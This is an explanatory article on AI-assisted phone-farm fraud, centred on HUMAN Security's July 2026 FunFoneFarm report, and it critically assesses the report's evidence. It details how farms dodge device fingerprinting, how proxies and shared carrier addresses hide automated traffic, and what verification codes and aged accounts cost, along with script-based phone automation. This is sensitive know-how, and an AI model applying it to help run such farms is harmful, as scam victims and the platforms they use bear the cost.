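# AI-enhanced phone fraud: the July 2026 FunFoneFarm warning and how phone farms work

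## What the researchers warned of in July 2026

AI-enhanced phone fraud is online fraud that a few people run from many mobile phones at once, using artificial intelligence (AI) for part of the work. The phones are usually part of a phone farm, a set of phones or bare phone circuit boards that an operator wires together and controls as one fleet. A farm can hold dozens or thousands of devices. The operator uses them to open and run accounts on dating apps, social networks and messaging services, so that each account appears to belong to an ordinary person with an ordinary phone. To victims, the accounts look like strangers who write to them, become friendly and eventually bring up money.

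HUMAN Security's Satori Threat Intelligence and Research Team published *FunFoneFarm and the Off-the-Shelf Scam Economy*, by Elizen, Santos and Sell, on 28 July 2026. It warns that everything a person needs to start running familiar scams is now sold openly, and that AI has removed much of the skill and labour that used to keep amateurs out. One person can therefore do what once took a team, for what the company estimates is less than $3,000 a month. The phrase "AI-enhanced phone fraud" comes from the headline of a news article about the research, Muncaster's *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (2026), which appeared the next day.

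FunFoneFarm is the company's name for this open market in phone-farm parts, software and AI tools. Elizen and colleagues make clear that no single perpetrator is behind it, although HUMAN Security's press release (2026) called it an "operation", which suggests a gang. They add that the parts are individually legal and often useful to honest customers.

### The kit, the tools and the scams

The Satori team bought a phone-farm kit and reverse engineered it to learn how its hardware and software work. They also surveyed what else is on sale or free to download, including marketplace listings, code repositories, video tutorials and Reddit posts. They then set up a few dating-app profiles and waited for scammers to message them.

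Elizen and colleagues group their findings into four layers. The hardware is a rack, in essence a large USB hub, that powers and connects old phones or salvaged phone circuit boards. People who don't want hardware can instead rent cloud phones, which are Android phones that run on a provider's servers and that the customer controls over the internet. Orchestration software lets one operator watch and control all the phones at once. The AI layer turns plain-language requests into scripts that tell the phones what to tap, and supplies chatbots that message people. These tools are built on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write, translate, converse and produce code.

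HUMAN Security said that only the last of these layers was new, since phone farms and romance scams both existed before. Gavin Reid, the company's chief information security officer, said that AI was "allowing a small number of operators to control large amounts of devices". That overstates what AI contributes. Operators control many phones centrally through the orchestration software, which they could do without AI. In the farm software that the team examined, the AI helps users write and test scripts, and Elizen and colleagues say that it is not an autonomous agent running the farm. The AI reduces the skill an operator needs, especially for automating a web browser, which the standard phone-scripting tool handles badly.

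A companion post, Santos's *When Fraud Becomes a Subscription* (2026), compares the market to cloud computing, which let people start software companies without buying servers. Santos also argues that AI is undercutting the forced labour many large scams have depended on, a much bigger claim than the one about scripts.

The team ties five sorts of abuse to this equipment:

- romance scams, in which a false partner asks for money or sells access;
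- investment fraud that begins as a romance or friendship;
- fake remote work, where the "employer" pays promptly for a few small tasks and then works up to a larger theft;
- the marketing of adult-content accounts, some with invented models, to subscribers who pay more at each step;
- astroturfed social media accounts, which pass off an organised campaign as the views of unconnected people.

Elizen and colleagues found no ad fraud, which is faking ad views or clicks for money. They say phone farms are often used to launch account takeovers and carding, the criminal use of stolen card numbers, but they describe no case of either.

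### Phone fraud without phone calls

The "phone fraud" in this research relies on written messages rather than voice calls, and scammers use the phone as a device and as an identity. Scam calls with AI-generated voices are a separate technique, and the July report gives no example of them.

According to the report, scammers use phones, even though a computer can send messages more cheaply, because these scams need both volume and believability. One approach to a stranger will probably fail, so the scammer makes many, and each account has to pass a platform's checks and convince the person reading. A laptop running a thousand browser sessions can produce the volume, but the sessions do not look like a thousand people. On a phone farm, every action comes from a real device with a real operating system and a real network connection. This reasoning fits cloud phones less well, since they are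 virtual devices. Scammers use them because they are convenient and make it possible to change the model and other identifiers that the device reports.

Phone farms are easy to confuse with SIM farms. A SIM card connects a phone to a mobile operator's network, and a SIM farm is a bank of these cards in modems or phones. Criminals use SIM farms to send messages in bulk, to receive the verification codes that platforms text to new users, or to relay internet traffic. Jackson (2026), in *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*, describes them as devices that can use five or more SIM cards, simultaneously or interchangeably, to send large numbers of texts or calls. He reports a British investigation that led to eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million payment card details, which people had given in reply to fraudulent messages. A British ban on SIM farms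 had just taken effect. That kind of fraud messages many people and collects their replies, whereas the phone-farm scams in HUMAN's report depend on long exchanges with one person at a time and use SIM cards mainly to supply numbers for registering accounts.

### Romance-baiting

Romance baiting is the most damaging scam that HUMAN describes. The scammer builds an emotional bond with the victim over weeks, then steers them into a fraudulent investment. HUMAN uses the older name, pig-butchering, which fraudsters coined to liken the victim to a pig fattened for slaughter. INTERPOL (2024) asked police, media and the public to say "romance baiting" instead because the older term stigmatises victims.

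*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how the scam proceeds, dividing it into three stages called Hook, Line and Sinker. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking, and five victims.

In the Hook, scammers contact large numbers of people through dating profiles or texts supposedly sent to a wrong number. Within the first few conversations, the worker has to learn the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team drops people who seem to have little money or interest and moves the rest to an encrypted messaging app, away from the dating platform's safeguards.

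During the Line, the slow part of the scam, the scammer writes to the target every day for weeks or months, mirrors their interests and keeps up a persona that is typically attractive, wealthy and self-made. One trafficking survivor told the interviewers about posing as a successful woman in the beauty industry, a trade chosen because most men would not ask about the details. The scammer gradually brings up investing, presenting it as friendly mentoring.

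In the Sinker, senior members of the operation take over. They bring the victim onto a fake investment platform that displays impressive gains, and often allow a small, real withdrawal early on to convince the victim that it works. Then they press for larger sums. When the victim tries to take the money out, they cite invented fees, a frozen account or a "system error" to demand more.

Almost all of this happens in text. Video calls are rare, and for those the scammers use a stand-in or deepfake software, which alters a face. Software that writes fluent, patient and friendly messages is therefore relevant to most of the scam, and Gressel and colleagues give this as their reason for studying LLMs here.

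HUMAN's four layers mainly concern the first stage. The farm supplies accounts and reach, and the chatbots that Elizen and colleagues found on sale handle early conversations and screen out people who are unlikely to pay. The July report covers the later stages in much less detail. It does not describe a fake investment platform or trace any victim's case through to a loss.

### What the team saw and what it inferred

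The best-supported part of the warning is that phone-farm equipment and services are openly on sale. The researchers examined the hardware directly and photographed its insides. They also examined helper apps, including one that starts screen mirroring when someone connects the phone by USB and another that scrolls through video feeds on its own. They documented marketplace listings, manuals, customer support, cloud-phone subscriptions, AI scripting assistants and dating chatbots.

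Their evidence about the scams themselves is thinner. The dating profiles had a fake photo and a deliberately dull biography, but drew dozens of messages within a few days. Elizen and colleagues took this as an early sign that much of the attention was automated. It may have been, but human scammers could also have sent the messages. The scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed approached people in bulk and found out afterwards who was worth pursuing, and a worker with a quota has little reason to skip a boring profile. The July report includes no comparison with a more appealing profile and no method for telling a bot from a person, so the number of messages doesn't show whether they were automated.

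Another conversation, about remote work, stalled when the researcher gave no account for the supposed employer to pay into. The team concluded that a bot could not get past that step. A person working from a script might have got stuck there too.

A larger gap in the evidence is that the team traces none of the accounts that wrote to its profiles back to a phone farm. The team shows that phone farms are for sale and that scammers approach people on dating apps, but someone with a single handset could have sent any of those messages. The closest evidence of a link is a video in the report that shows software automatically creating and managing dating-app accounts, together with the open trade in account warm-up, which means building up an account's age and activity before use so that a platform trusts it. This evidence makes it likely that some scammers use phone farms to run dating-app accounts,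 but it doesn't show how many.

Elizen and colleagues count no victims, identify no operator and do not estimate what share of romance scams runs on phone farms. They predict that the number of capable scammers will keep climbing, based on falling costs and skill requirements rather than a measured trend in scammer numbers. Their only figure for harm, $27.8 billion a year lost to romance scams and romance-baiting, covers all such scams, whether or not they used phone farms. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, noticed that the figure has no named source.

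### The August follow-up

On 27 August HUMAN published a short post about the undercover work, Elizen's *What happens when cybersecurity researchers intentionally take the bait from a scammer?* (2026). It differs from the July report on two points that affect how much the dating-app evidence can show.

The first concerns the bait profiles, which were dull on purpose in July. In August Elizen describes profiles that looked like "the ideal mark", with signs of some wealth, a stable career, loneliness and a wish for a serious relationship. Such a person would attract human and automated scammers alike. If these were the same profiles, the July argument fails, because it inferred automation from the profiles' dullness. If they were different ones, the post should have made that clear, but it gives neither dates nor the number of profiles.

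The July and August accounts also differ on where the conversations led. The July report details one exchange with "Lisa", who insisted that "Lisa is not a bot". After some friendly talk, "Lisa" sent a shortened link that opened a demo account on an established, legitimate trading platform. The link carried an affiliate code, which would earn its owner a commission if the target signed up and deposited money. The August account says the conversations led to "fraudulent cryptocurrency platforms", which the researchers reached after simulating weeks of trust-building, whereas the July team had spoken of several days of testing.

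Both accounts could be true. The July report also mentions one complete romance-baiting pitch without describing where it led, and the August post may draw on that conversation or on later ones. The difference still matters because someone who sends a target to a real broker collects a commission, while someone who controls a fake platform can keep the whole deposit. Only the fake platform matches the Sinker stage that Gressel and colleagues describe. In July, Elizen and colleagues nevertheless used the "Lisa" link to illustrate how "these scams" in general make money.

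Elizen also writes that the team "witnessed firsthand" how phone-farm software and AI let a single operator manage hundreds of conversations at once. However, a person receiving the messages sees only one conversation, and neither publication describes the team observing a working scam from the operator's side. The claim is therefore better read as describing what the tools could do.

HUMAN has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells fraud detection, and it advertises its product as a defence against phone farm attacks in the July report, the press release and Santos's post. This is no reason to doubt the photographs of the kit, but it makes the absence of numbers more noticeable. HUMAN says that it analyses more than a quadrillion digital interactions a year, yet the report uses none of that traffic to estimate how much fraud comes from phone farms. The team also withheld some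 of the signs by which it recognises a farm device, saying that scammers can fake them. The caution is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot test how well the detection works. Elizen and colleagues do not present the product as a cure. They write that because FunFoneFarm is a scattered market, "no single company or tool can make it disappear", and they call for several layers of defence, shared between companies, and for scepticism among the people scammers approach.

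## The phones, connections and accounts behind the scams

When someone opens an account on a dating app, the company has to guess whether this is an ordinary new customer or a person who already runs fifty other accounts. It relies mainly on four things: the device, its network address, the phone number used to register and, later, the account's history. None of these proves that the customer is honest, or even human, but they help because an ordinary person already has one of each, while someone who wants hundreds of accounts has to find hundreds. Researchers who study scams face the same checks. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes decoy accounts built to attract scammers, each with its own home internet address and phone number.

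A phone farm supplies the devices. Other businesses sell the addresses, the numbers and the history.

### From click farms to rented phones

Platforms began to check devices because of the trade in fake likes and followers, whose history the security company Group-IB traces in a 2026 report on cloud phones. The first sellers clicked by hand, then automated the clicking and ran many accounts from one phone. An app can read a phone's model, processor, serial numbers and similar details, which together make up a device fingerprint, so dozens of accounts with the same fingerprint were easy to spot. Many apps therefore capped the number of accounts that one device could open or manage.

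Sellers then turned to emulators, programs that make a computer behave like an Android phone. Developers use them to test apps, and one computer can run many at once. But an emulator usually runs on a desktop processor, often lacks a camera or GPS, and has files that no real phone contains. According to Group-IB, large platforms came to recognise common emulators at least 95% of the time, though it gives no source for that figure.

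Real phones avoided the problem but cost more. Operators built racks of them, sometimes holding thousands of phones, and connected them through USB hubs. Between 2020 and 2023, a new industry began renting out these phones over the internet. It advertised to game players, app testers and social media marketers, and fraudsters became customers too. Malwarebytes' *Criminals are renting virtual phones to bypass bank security* (2026) gives a similar outline, but starts with companies that set up racks of phones for testing and later found they could rent them out.

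The physical farms changed as well. Staff of Fraud Blocker, a company that sells protection against fake advertising clicks, visited several in Hanoi in June 2026. Fraud Blocker's *A Rare Look at the “Box Phone Farms”* (2026) describes stacked metal boxes full of circuit boards, which replaced the shelves of handsets that people tapped on in earlier farms. The operators included a former software engineer and a man who said he had been a rocket scientist. Some customers abroad had bought whole warehouses of the boxes, which the Vietnamese seller installed and maintained.

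Fraud Blocker says a mid-sized farm handles 400,000 to 500,000 fake accounts. It does not say how many boards that takes, but even a farm with 5,000 boards would need to run 80 to 100 accounts on each. So these farms do not give every account its own phone. They sell views and followers, and can keep operating after losing many accounts at once. A romance scammer needs an account to last through a long conversation and so has more reason to keep accounts apart, which makes the Hanoi figures a poor guide to how many victims a farm of a given size could reach.

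### Inside the rack

The kit that Elizen and colleagues took apart holds 20 phones, each reduced to its circuit board. The box has a power supply, a USB connection to the controlling computer and an ethernet port, but does no computing of its own. The parts are standard and the kit arrives assembled, so the buyer doesn't have to engineer anything.

Bare boards are enough because they hold nearly everything an app checks, including the processor and the IMEI, the serial number that identifies a handset to mobile networks. The screen and casing are for a human user. Removing the battery also makes the farm safer. Fraud Blocker reports that swollen lithium batteries were a serious fire hazard when operators kept hundreds of complete phones charging all day. The cases in Hanoi each held between 20 and more than 40 boards, with strong fans and one shared power supply. Some of the newer cases connect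 the boards to the control computer wirelessly, which eliminates most of the USB cables.

The boards come from broken handsets, wholesale lots and factory rejects, often several generations old, according to HUMAN's researchers. Operators in Hanoi told Fraud Blocker that they buy cracked or outdated Android phones second-hand for roughly $10 to a little over $100 each. HUMAN puts the price of a box with 20 boards at $1,000, or $50 a phone, which is within that range.

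An app identifies such a board as a genuine phone from a known manufacturer, which in a sense it is. But platforms can examine more than a device's fingerprint, and HUMAN says it can recognise farm devices by other signs. Fraud Blocker therefore overstates the case when it says that such a board looks exactly like a person holding a handset.

### Renting a phone in a data centre

Operators who subscribe to cloud phones don't need their own rack of phones. HUMAN's report describes cloud phones as virtual devices, but Group-IB uses the term for both an Android system that runs as software on a server and a real phone board in a data centre that customers reach over the internet. Even the software kind looks more like a real phone than an emulator does, because it typically runs on ARM chips, as real phones do.

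Renting is cheaper only for a short time. HUMAN puts the price of 25 cloud phones with support at $1,200 a month, or $48 each, so renting costs as much as buying a board after about a month. Group-IB found one large service that charges $10 to $30 a month per phone, at which rate renting matches the cost of buying after between two and five months. Neither comparison counts electricity, space or the operator's time. Services also rent phones by the hour, from about ten cents, which suits someone who needs one briefly or wants to try the business before spending much on it.

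It is harder to rank the two on realism. A salvaged board has the genuine identity its maker gave it, while a cloud phone's identity can be partly invented, since the customer can change the model and other identifiers it reports. Group-IB says in one place that cloud phones have authentic serial numbers from real parts, and in another that customers can regenerate or copy those numbers in batches. Given the two kinds of product, both statements can be true of the market as a whole, but they can hardly both be true of the same phone at the same time. If a customer changes a phone's model, every detail an app can read has to match the false one, whereas an unaltered board just reports its real details.

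Cloud phones are easier to replace than physical ones. If a platform bans a physical phone by its fingerprint, the owner may have to open the box and swap in another $50 board. A cloud customer can reset the phone or give it a new identity from the same window. HUMAN's researchers saw one service that offered a home internet address during setup and linked to an "antidetect" browser, which hides the details that would tie several accounts to one user.

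Cloud phones can also change hands, which has become a serious problem for banks. Many banks tie a customer's account to one phone and treat transfers from a different phone as suspicious. That used to hamper people who deal in mule accounts (bank accounts that receive stolen money), because each handover meant a new device. Group-IB found sellers offering an account and the cloud phone used to open it for $50 to $200. The buyer logs in to the same phone, so the bank sees no change of device. Some of the account holders had sold their details without knowing how they would be used, and others had given them to callers who posed as bank staff or officials.

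The report from Group-IB, which sells fraud detection to banks, calls the problem industrial in scale. Its only original loss estimate is a total of $150,000 for Uzbekistan, based on the number of active cloud phones the company's product detected there. That small figure covers only bank fraud in one country. The sale listings are evidence that the method exists, but the estimate is weaker evidence of how common it has become.

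### Borrowed connections

Every device on the internet connects through an IP address, a number that a platform can use to look up the network's owner and an approximate location. A data-centre address looks odd on a dating app because users rarely connect from servers. Twenty boards in one room would also normally share one address, making it easier for a platform to link them. Farms therefore send their traffic through proxies, relays that make it appear to come from another connection.

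Residential proxies route traffic through ordinary homes' internet connections. *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) lists products that carry the relay software, including cheap digital picture frames, Android streaming boxes, smart TV apps, browser extensions and pirated games. Some people agree, at least formally, to share their connection. *Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026) describes apps that offer a reward or a little money for unused bandwidth without making plain that strangers' traffic will then go out through the user's home connection.

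These networks can be very large. On 2 July 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of domains belonging to NetNut, a proxy service run by a publicly traded company. Krebs (2026) reports in *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* that several security firms had linked NetNut to a network of at least two million compromised devices, whose owners had given little or no consent. Krebs lists the main uses as web scraping, advertising fraud and account takeover, and does not mention romance scams. HUMAN's evidence that phone farms use home addresses is the offer it saw from the cloud-phone service and the price list it compiled, in which 20 addresses cost $50 a month.

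The platform can no longer rely on the address as evidence of who is using the account. The address leads to a real home in the right city, but the people who live there have nothing to do with the account.

Mobile proxies relay traffic through a phone or a modem with a SIM card, so that it comes out of a mobile carrier's network. They are harder to block because carriers place hundreds or thousands of customers behind one public address, an arrangement called carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT). Carriers do this because IPv4, the older and still widespread addressing system, allows only 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries had run out of unallocated ones by the early 2010s. A platform that blocks a shared address to stop one scammer also blocks everyone else using it. The scammer can reconnect to the carrier and will often receive a different address, so the block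 may affect only the other customers.

*One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed of Cloudflare, measures how bystanders fare. Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The researchers collected about 200,000 addresses known to be shared by carriers' customers, 180,000 belonging to proxies and virtual private networks, and close to 900,000 with a single subscriber. They trained a classifier to tell the three kinds apart, and it was right 98% of the time on addresses outside its training data.

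They then compared how much of the traffic from each kind of address was automated. The share was almost the same for the typical address, at 4.8% for those shared by carriers' customers and 4.7% for others. On average, the shared addresses had less automated traffic, at 7% against 13.1%. Websites still limited the number of requests from shared addresses three times as often. This affects users in Africa and much of Asia more than Europeans or Americans, because carriers there have fewer addresses per customer.

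A scammer would want to use a shared address because it makes automated traffic less conspicuous. In the same data, an address that only a bot operator uses can reach 100% automated traffic, which makes it easy to flag. Most shared addresses stay below 15% because ordinary customers' traffic dilutes the bot traffic. Cloudflare's classifier can warn a website that an address is shared, which can prevent it from blocking ordinary customers by mistake. But because the classifier labels addresses rather than customers, it cannot identify which customer is running a farm.

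### The ProxySmart study

The largest published count of mobile proxy farms comes from Infrawatch, a company that maps internet infrastructure. Its April report, *Inside The Mobile Farm* (2026), covers ProxySmart, a software package from Minsk, Belarus. Owners of racks of phones or modems use it to manage the devices, sign up customers and sell them access, and they pay according to the number of SIM cards. Each installation has a web control panel, and every panel sends the same data in response to a visitor's first request. Infrawatch searched the internet for that data, so it also found panels from which larger operators had removed the ProxySmart name.

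Eighty-seven exposed panels in 17 countries were linked to at least 94 physical locations, 24 companies that sell proxies and 35 mobile carriers. Help Net Security's *A single platform powers SIM farm proxy networks across 17 countries* reports that most of the farms were in the United States, spread over 19 states. They clustered in big cities with strong 4G and 5G coverage. The equipment was mostly consumer modems and Android phones on unlimited data plans.

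These figures are a minimum for one product. They count locations and the panels that anyone could reach from the internet, but not phones, SIM cards or customers. One panel might manage five modems or five hundred. Infrawatch's summary refers to 87 "physical SIM farms", which confuses the panels with the 94 locations. The company believes that ProxySmart supports a large portion of all mobile proxies, but it gives no total to check this against.

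How people use the connections is even less certain. Some of the 24 sellers advertised them for creating accounts and posting on social platforms, and few asked customers to prove who they were. A Russian service sold American connections as a way to get around censorship and use AI services unavailable in Russia. Lloyd Davies, Infrawatch's chief executive, thought the farms were "highly likely to be facilitating large-scale fraud operations". The advertising makes that plausible, but Infrawatch did not trace any fraud to a panel, and it sells a product that finds panels.

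ProxySmart objected within a day. Its spokesman, Alex Zak, complained that Infrawatch had not contacted the company before publishing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover ProxySmart Software Powering 90+ SIM Farms*. Zak said the product only routes internet data and can neither send texts nor place calls. He said customers use it to check that advertisements appear correctly, protect brands, do security research and test apps. Da Costa later added a statement from Zak to *Industrial-Scale SIM Farm-As-A-Service Operation Discovered*, an article on the study. In it, Zak distanced ProxySmart from the SIM equipment that police had seized in New York and Latvia. Zak also quoted the journalist Catalin Cimpanu, who had written that some of the clients were "legitimate companies with real corporate identities".

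Infrawatch and ProxySmart disagree about whether the app ProxySmart installs on farm phones can send and receive texts. Infrawatch examined the app and reports that it can. ProxySmart denies this, and Digiworld's *Understanding ProxySmart’s data-path proxy infrastructure*, which makes the company's case more fully, also says the app has no function for intercepting one-time codes. ProxySmart offers to let qualified researchers inspect the app if they sign a non-disclosure agreement. The dispute matters because a rack that could receive texts would supply a phone number along with each IP address. If ProxySmart is right, its customers have to get phone numbers elsewhere, but the company does not dispute that they still get a mobile connection.

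Infrawatch and ProxySmart also disagree about a feature that changes which operating system a connection appears to come from. Infrawatch calls it spoofing, since an operator can choose Windows, macOS, iOS or Android from a list. ProxySmart says it makes the connection match the customer's real system so that websites don't flag legitimate traffic. Both may well be describing the same feature. An operator can choose the customer's real system or a different one, and the software has no evident way to require the real one.

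### Phone numbers and verification codes

Most large platforms text a code to new users and ask them to type it in. This shows that the person can receive messages at that number. It also makes accounts harder to open, since numbers are limited and carriers in many countries ask for identification before providing one. Platforms can also cap the number of accounts per number. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023) found that Google allowed two accounts on one number and Amazon one, while Facebook accepted an email address instead.

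A market grew to meet this requirement. Vendors keep thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers, receive the code on a customer's behalf and pass it on. Disposable numbers also let people receive a text without using their own number. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) examined the messages arriving at such numbers and found that nearly 80% contained a one-time code. The volume had grown from thousands of messages a year in 2018 to millions. Banks and government services also sent codes to these numbers, so in many cases the senders were not checking what kind of number they were texting.

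The economics depend on sharing. *Identity Amortization* (2026) works this out for Google accounts, using prices that Thomas and colleagues published more than ten years ago. Suppose a SIM card costs *K*, *g* accounts share it, and each account has further costs of its own, *c*, for things such as an email address. The cost per account is then

*K*/*g* + *c*

In the old price data, a SIM card bought in bulk cost 14 to 42 cents, and *c* was about half a cent. *Identity Amortization* assumes that one card can serve five accounts, because Thomas and colleagues found that 58% of abusive accounts belonged to groups of five or more on related numbers. At the lower SIM price, each fake account then costs 3.4 cents, while an honest user who needs only one account pays 14.6 cents. A requirement meant to burden people with many accounts therefore costs single-account users the most per account. The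 prices are out of date, but the formula shows why the cap on accounts per number matters so much. With a cap of one, the cheapest fake account costs as much as an honest one.

Current prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which University of Cambridge researchers launched to track the market daily. Their paper, *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, appeared in *Science* in December 2025 and covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the team identified 17 vendors of verification codes, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. A program collects the price of a code and the number in stock for every combination of country and platform from a few of these vendors (five according to the methodology page, four at any one time according to the university). The published average gives more weight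 to the vendors and numbers with more stock.

The averages in the table cover the year to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

| Country of the number | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
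| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| | | Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

Codes are expensive in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers must show photo identification. In the cheapest countries, a code can sell for less than any SIM card costs. This is possible because one card serves hundreds of platforms, according to Anton Dek, one of the study's leaders. The vendor recovers the price of the card from popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, and the rest of its sales are profit. *Identity Amortization* describes the same sharing of costs within a single platform. Here the cost is spread across many platforms, so one platform's cap on accounts per number does not prevent it.

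These are advertised prices, and what buyers get for them varies widely. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time and codes from another more than 90%. If the first vendor charged for failures, a working account would cost nearly five times the listed price. Dek attributes much of the gap to the type of number. Virtual numbers, which businesses can order by the thousand, often carry data that identifies the provider, and many platforms now refuse them. A number on a physical SIM from an ordinary carrier looks like any other customer's. The index weights prices by stock, so a vendor with a huge supply of poor virtual numbers would pull the average down, and an account that works probably costs more than the table suggests.

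High prices for a country's phone numbers also protect that country less than they appear to. Jon Roozenbeek, who led the study with Dek, says a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most readers noticing. During the study, someone who wanted to reach Japanese users on a platform like Facebook could use an eight-cent Russian number. Vendors suspended Russian numbers in September 2025, after Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, but kept selling numbers from other countries. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other people can see the number and its country, so the buyer needs a local one. Prices for those two apps rose by an average of 15% and 12% in the month before national elections, while Facebook and Instagram prices showed no such link. The researchers attribute the increases to demand from influence campaigns.

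Romance scammers have a similar reason to want local numbers, since someone who claims to live in Chicago would have to explain a foreign prefix. These scams often start on a dating app, where a verified account is cheap. Grindr has the lowest price in the table, and Tinder is among the platforms with the most codes for sale. The scammer and victim then move to a messaging app for weeks of conversation, and an account there costs more, about a dollar. That is still trivial compared with what one victim can lose, so paying for codes hinders someone who sends spam to millions much more than someone who needs a few dozen durable accounts.

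One police case ties the trade in numbers directly to investment fraud, a link that HUMAN's report lacks. Apraj (2026) reports in *Mumbai Cyber Crime* that police in Mumbai arrested three people in September for allegedly supplying fake WhatsApp accounts to fraudsters overseas, and seized 669 SIM cards and 100 handsets. The police were investigating an alleged investment scam worth 2.23 million rupees. No court has yet tested the allegations, but the equipment, with six or seven cards for every phone, is what one would expect of a small supplier.

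### Account age and warm-up

Once a code has got an account through registration, platforms trust the account more if it has existed for some time without unusual activity than if it opened yesterday and has already messaged forty strangers. Age is a useful test because a farm cannot make its accounts age faster by adding phones.

It can, however, warm accounts up so that they look established before a scam begins. HUMAN's researchers found guides to warm-up on Reddit and in vendors' documentation, and sellers who openly offer it as a service. Part of the audience is legitimate, since a marketing agency with a new client account also wants to avoid looking like a spammer. Elizen and colleagues think that sellers deliberately keep the difference between legitimate and fraudulent use vague.

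Buyers who don't want to wait for a new account to age can buy one that is already aged. HUMAN reports that aged accounts sell on the dark web for $20 each, more than 75 times the Cambridge average of 26 cents for an American verification code. The comparison is rough, because HUMAN does not say which platforms or what account age its price refers to, but it suggests that an account with a history costs far more than the code used to open a new one.

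Cheap hardware appeals to operators partly because accounts need a history. An account earns nothing while it is warming up, but it still needs a phone and a connection. With boards at $50, an operator can afford to keep many accounts in reserve while a few are in use, and replace the ones that platforms ban. The operator loses the weeks spent preparing a banned account, so a ban late in preparation does more damage than a refusal at registration.

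How long a scam account has to last depends on the platform. A scammer needs the dating profile only until the conversation moves to a messaging app. If the dating app removes the profile the next day, the scammer can still reach the victim through the messaging account, which has to last for weeks.

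## How one operator controls many phones, and what AI adds

Orchestration software lets one person control a rack of 20 phones without tapping each one by hand. It shows every phone's screen on one computer and sends the operator's instructions to all of them at once. Elizen and colleagues found several such programs, some free and open source, so the buyer of a farm doesn't have to write one.

Each phone also needs a program to carry out the instructions. The HUMAN team calls Auto.js the de facto standard for this. It runs small scripts on an Android phone, written in JavaScript, a common programming language. Its project page compares it to UiAutomator, Google's framework for testing apps. A farm script works much like a test script. It opens an app, finds a control and presses it.

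Auto.js finds the control through an Android accessibility service. Android Developers' *Create an accessibility service* defines this as an app that helps users with disabilities, or people who temporarily can't fully interact with their device. It runs in the background, inspects what is on the screen and acts in other apps on the user's behalf. Screen readers and voice control work this way, and a script can use the same access to find and press buttons.

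Suppose an operator wants 20 phones to press a button labelled "Refresh" in a weather app:

1. The operator picks the phones on the control computer and starts a script.
2. The orchestration software passes the instruction to each phone, where Auto.js runs the script.
3. The script asks the accessibility service what is on the screen. Android answers with an accessibility tree, a nested list of the items on display, with details such as their text, their position and whether a user can press them.
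4. The script searches the tree for a button with the text "Refresh".
5. The accessibility service simulates a tap on it, and the app refreshes the forecast.
6. The script goes on to its next line, or waits for an event such as a notification.

None of these steps requires AI. The script looks for a label rather than a fixed point on the screen, so it can also work on phones with different screen sizes. This helps when the rack holds salvaged boards from several models.

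### Where fixed scripts break

A script can handle only what its writer foresaw. If an app update renames a button, the script's search for the old name finds nothing. If a request to rate the app covers the screen, the script may wait for a button it can't reach, or press the wrong thing. Every phone in a farm runs the same script, so one app update can stop all of them on the same day.

Web pages cause a different problem, because Auto.js can't easily read or act on them. An ordinary app usually builds its screen from standard Android controls, which appear in the accessibility tree, but a browser draws the page itself. Elizen and colleagues include a recording of Auto.js struggling to operate a browser. They think this matters a great deal because so much scam activity happens in browsers, and they cite dating sites, social sites and the route to trading platforms. The last example is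 weaker, because victims open the trading platform on their own phones and the farm doesn't need to automate that step.

In *ScopeAct*, Zhang (2026) sorted 14,823 operations that seven AI systems had performed in ordinary Android apps. A program could have built 82.6% of them directly from the accessibility tree and from system actions such as Back and Home. Another 11.1% involved typing or editing text, which a script can also do if the operator knows beforehand what to type. Only 6.3% were taps or drags at a spot with no labelled control. So a script can usually find what it needs in ordinary apps, and its main weakness is that it can't adapt when the screen is not the one its writer expected.

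### AI as a script writer

The AI assistant that the HUMAN team examined turns the operator's request into code and helps to test it. The phones then run that code like any other, and no AI decides what to press. HUMAN Security told the press, more loosely, that AI helps operators "manage devices through natural language interfaces", which could easily be taken to mean that someone gives the farm a goal and the farm works out how to achieve it.

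An AI-written script breaks for the same reasons as a programmer's, but it should be easier to repair, since the operator can describe the new pop-up and ask for a corrected version. Elizen and colleagues write that the assistant solves the browser problem. It can't make web pages more readable to Auto.js, so presumably it writes code for the separate browser tools, which operators already had to use and which took engineering skill.

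Elizen and colleagues write in their summary that AI is "removing the technical skill" that once kept people out, but in the body of the report they write that it removes "much of" that skill. Their evidence for both claims is a set of screenshots and a video of the assistant in use. They don't report asking someone who can't program to automate an app with it, or measuring how many of its scripts worked and for how long.

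*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that general AI models can automate a phone. The researchers gave ordinary coding assistants, with no special training on phones, everyday Android tasks that they had to complete by typing commands, without seeing the screen. The assistants completed between 55% and 72% of the tasks, depending on the model. The best of them slightly outperformed three systems that worked from screenshots, two of which had been trained on phone tasks. An assistant deleted a video with three commands, while a screenshot system needed seven steps on the screen.

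But the assistants had expert help. Gu and colleagues wrote them instructions based on Android's developer documentation and built tools for jobs such as searching files and querying databases. The tools made a clear difference to the weaker models but no consistent difference to the stronger ones. Direct access to files and databases would also be less useful on a dating app, which keeps its messages on the company's servers. The experiment makes it very plausible that an AI assistant can write a working phone script, but it doesn't show that a novice with an assistant can keep a farm running.

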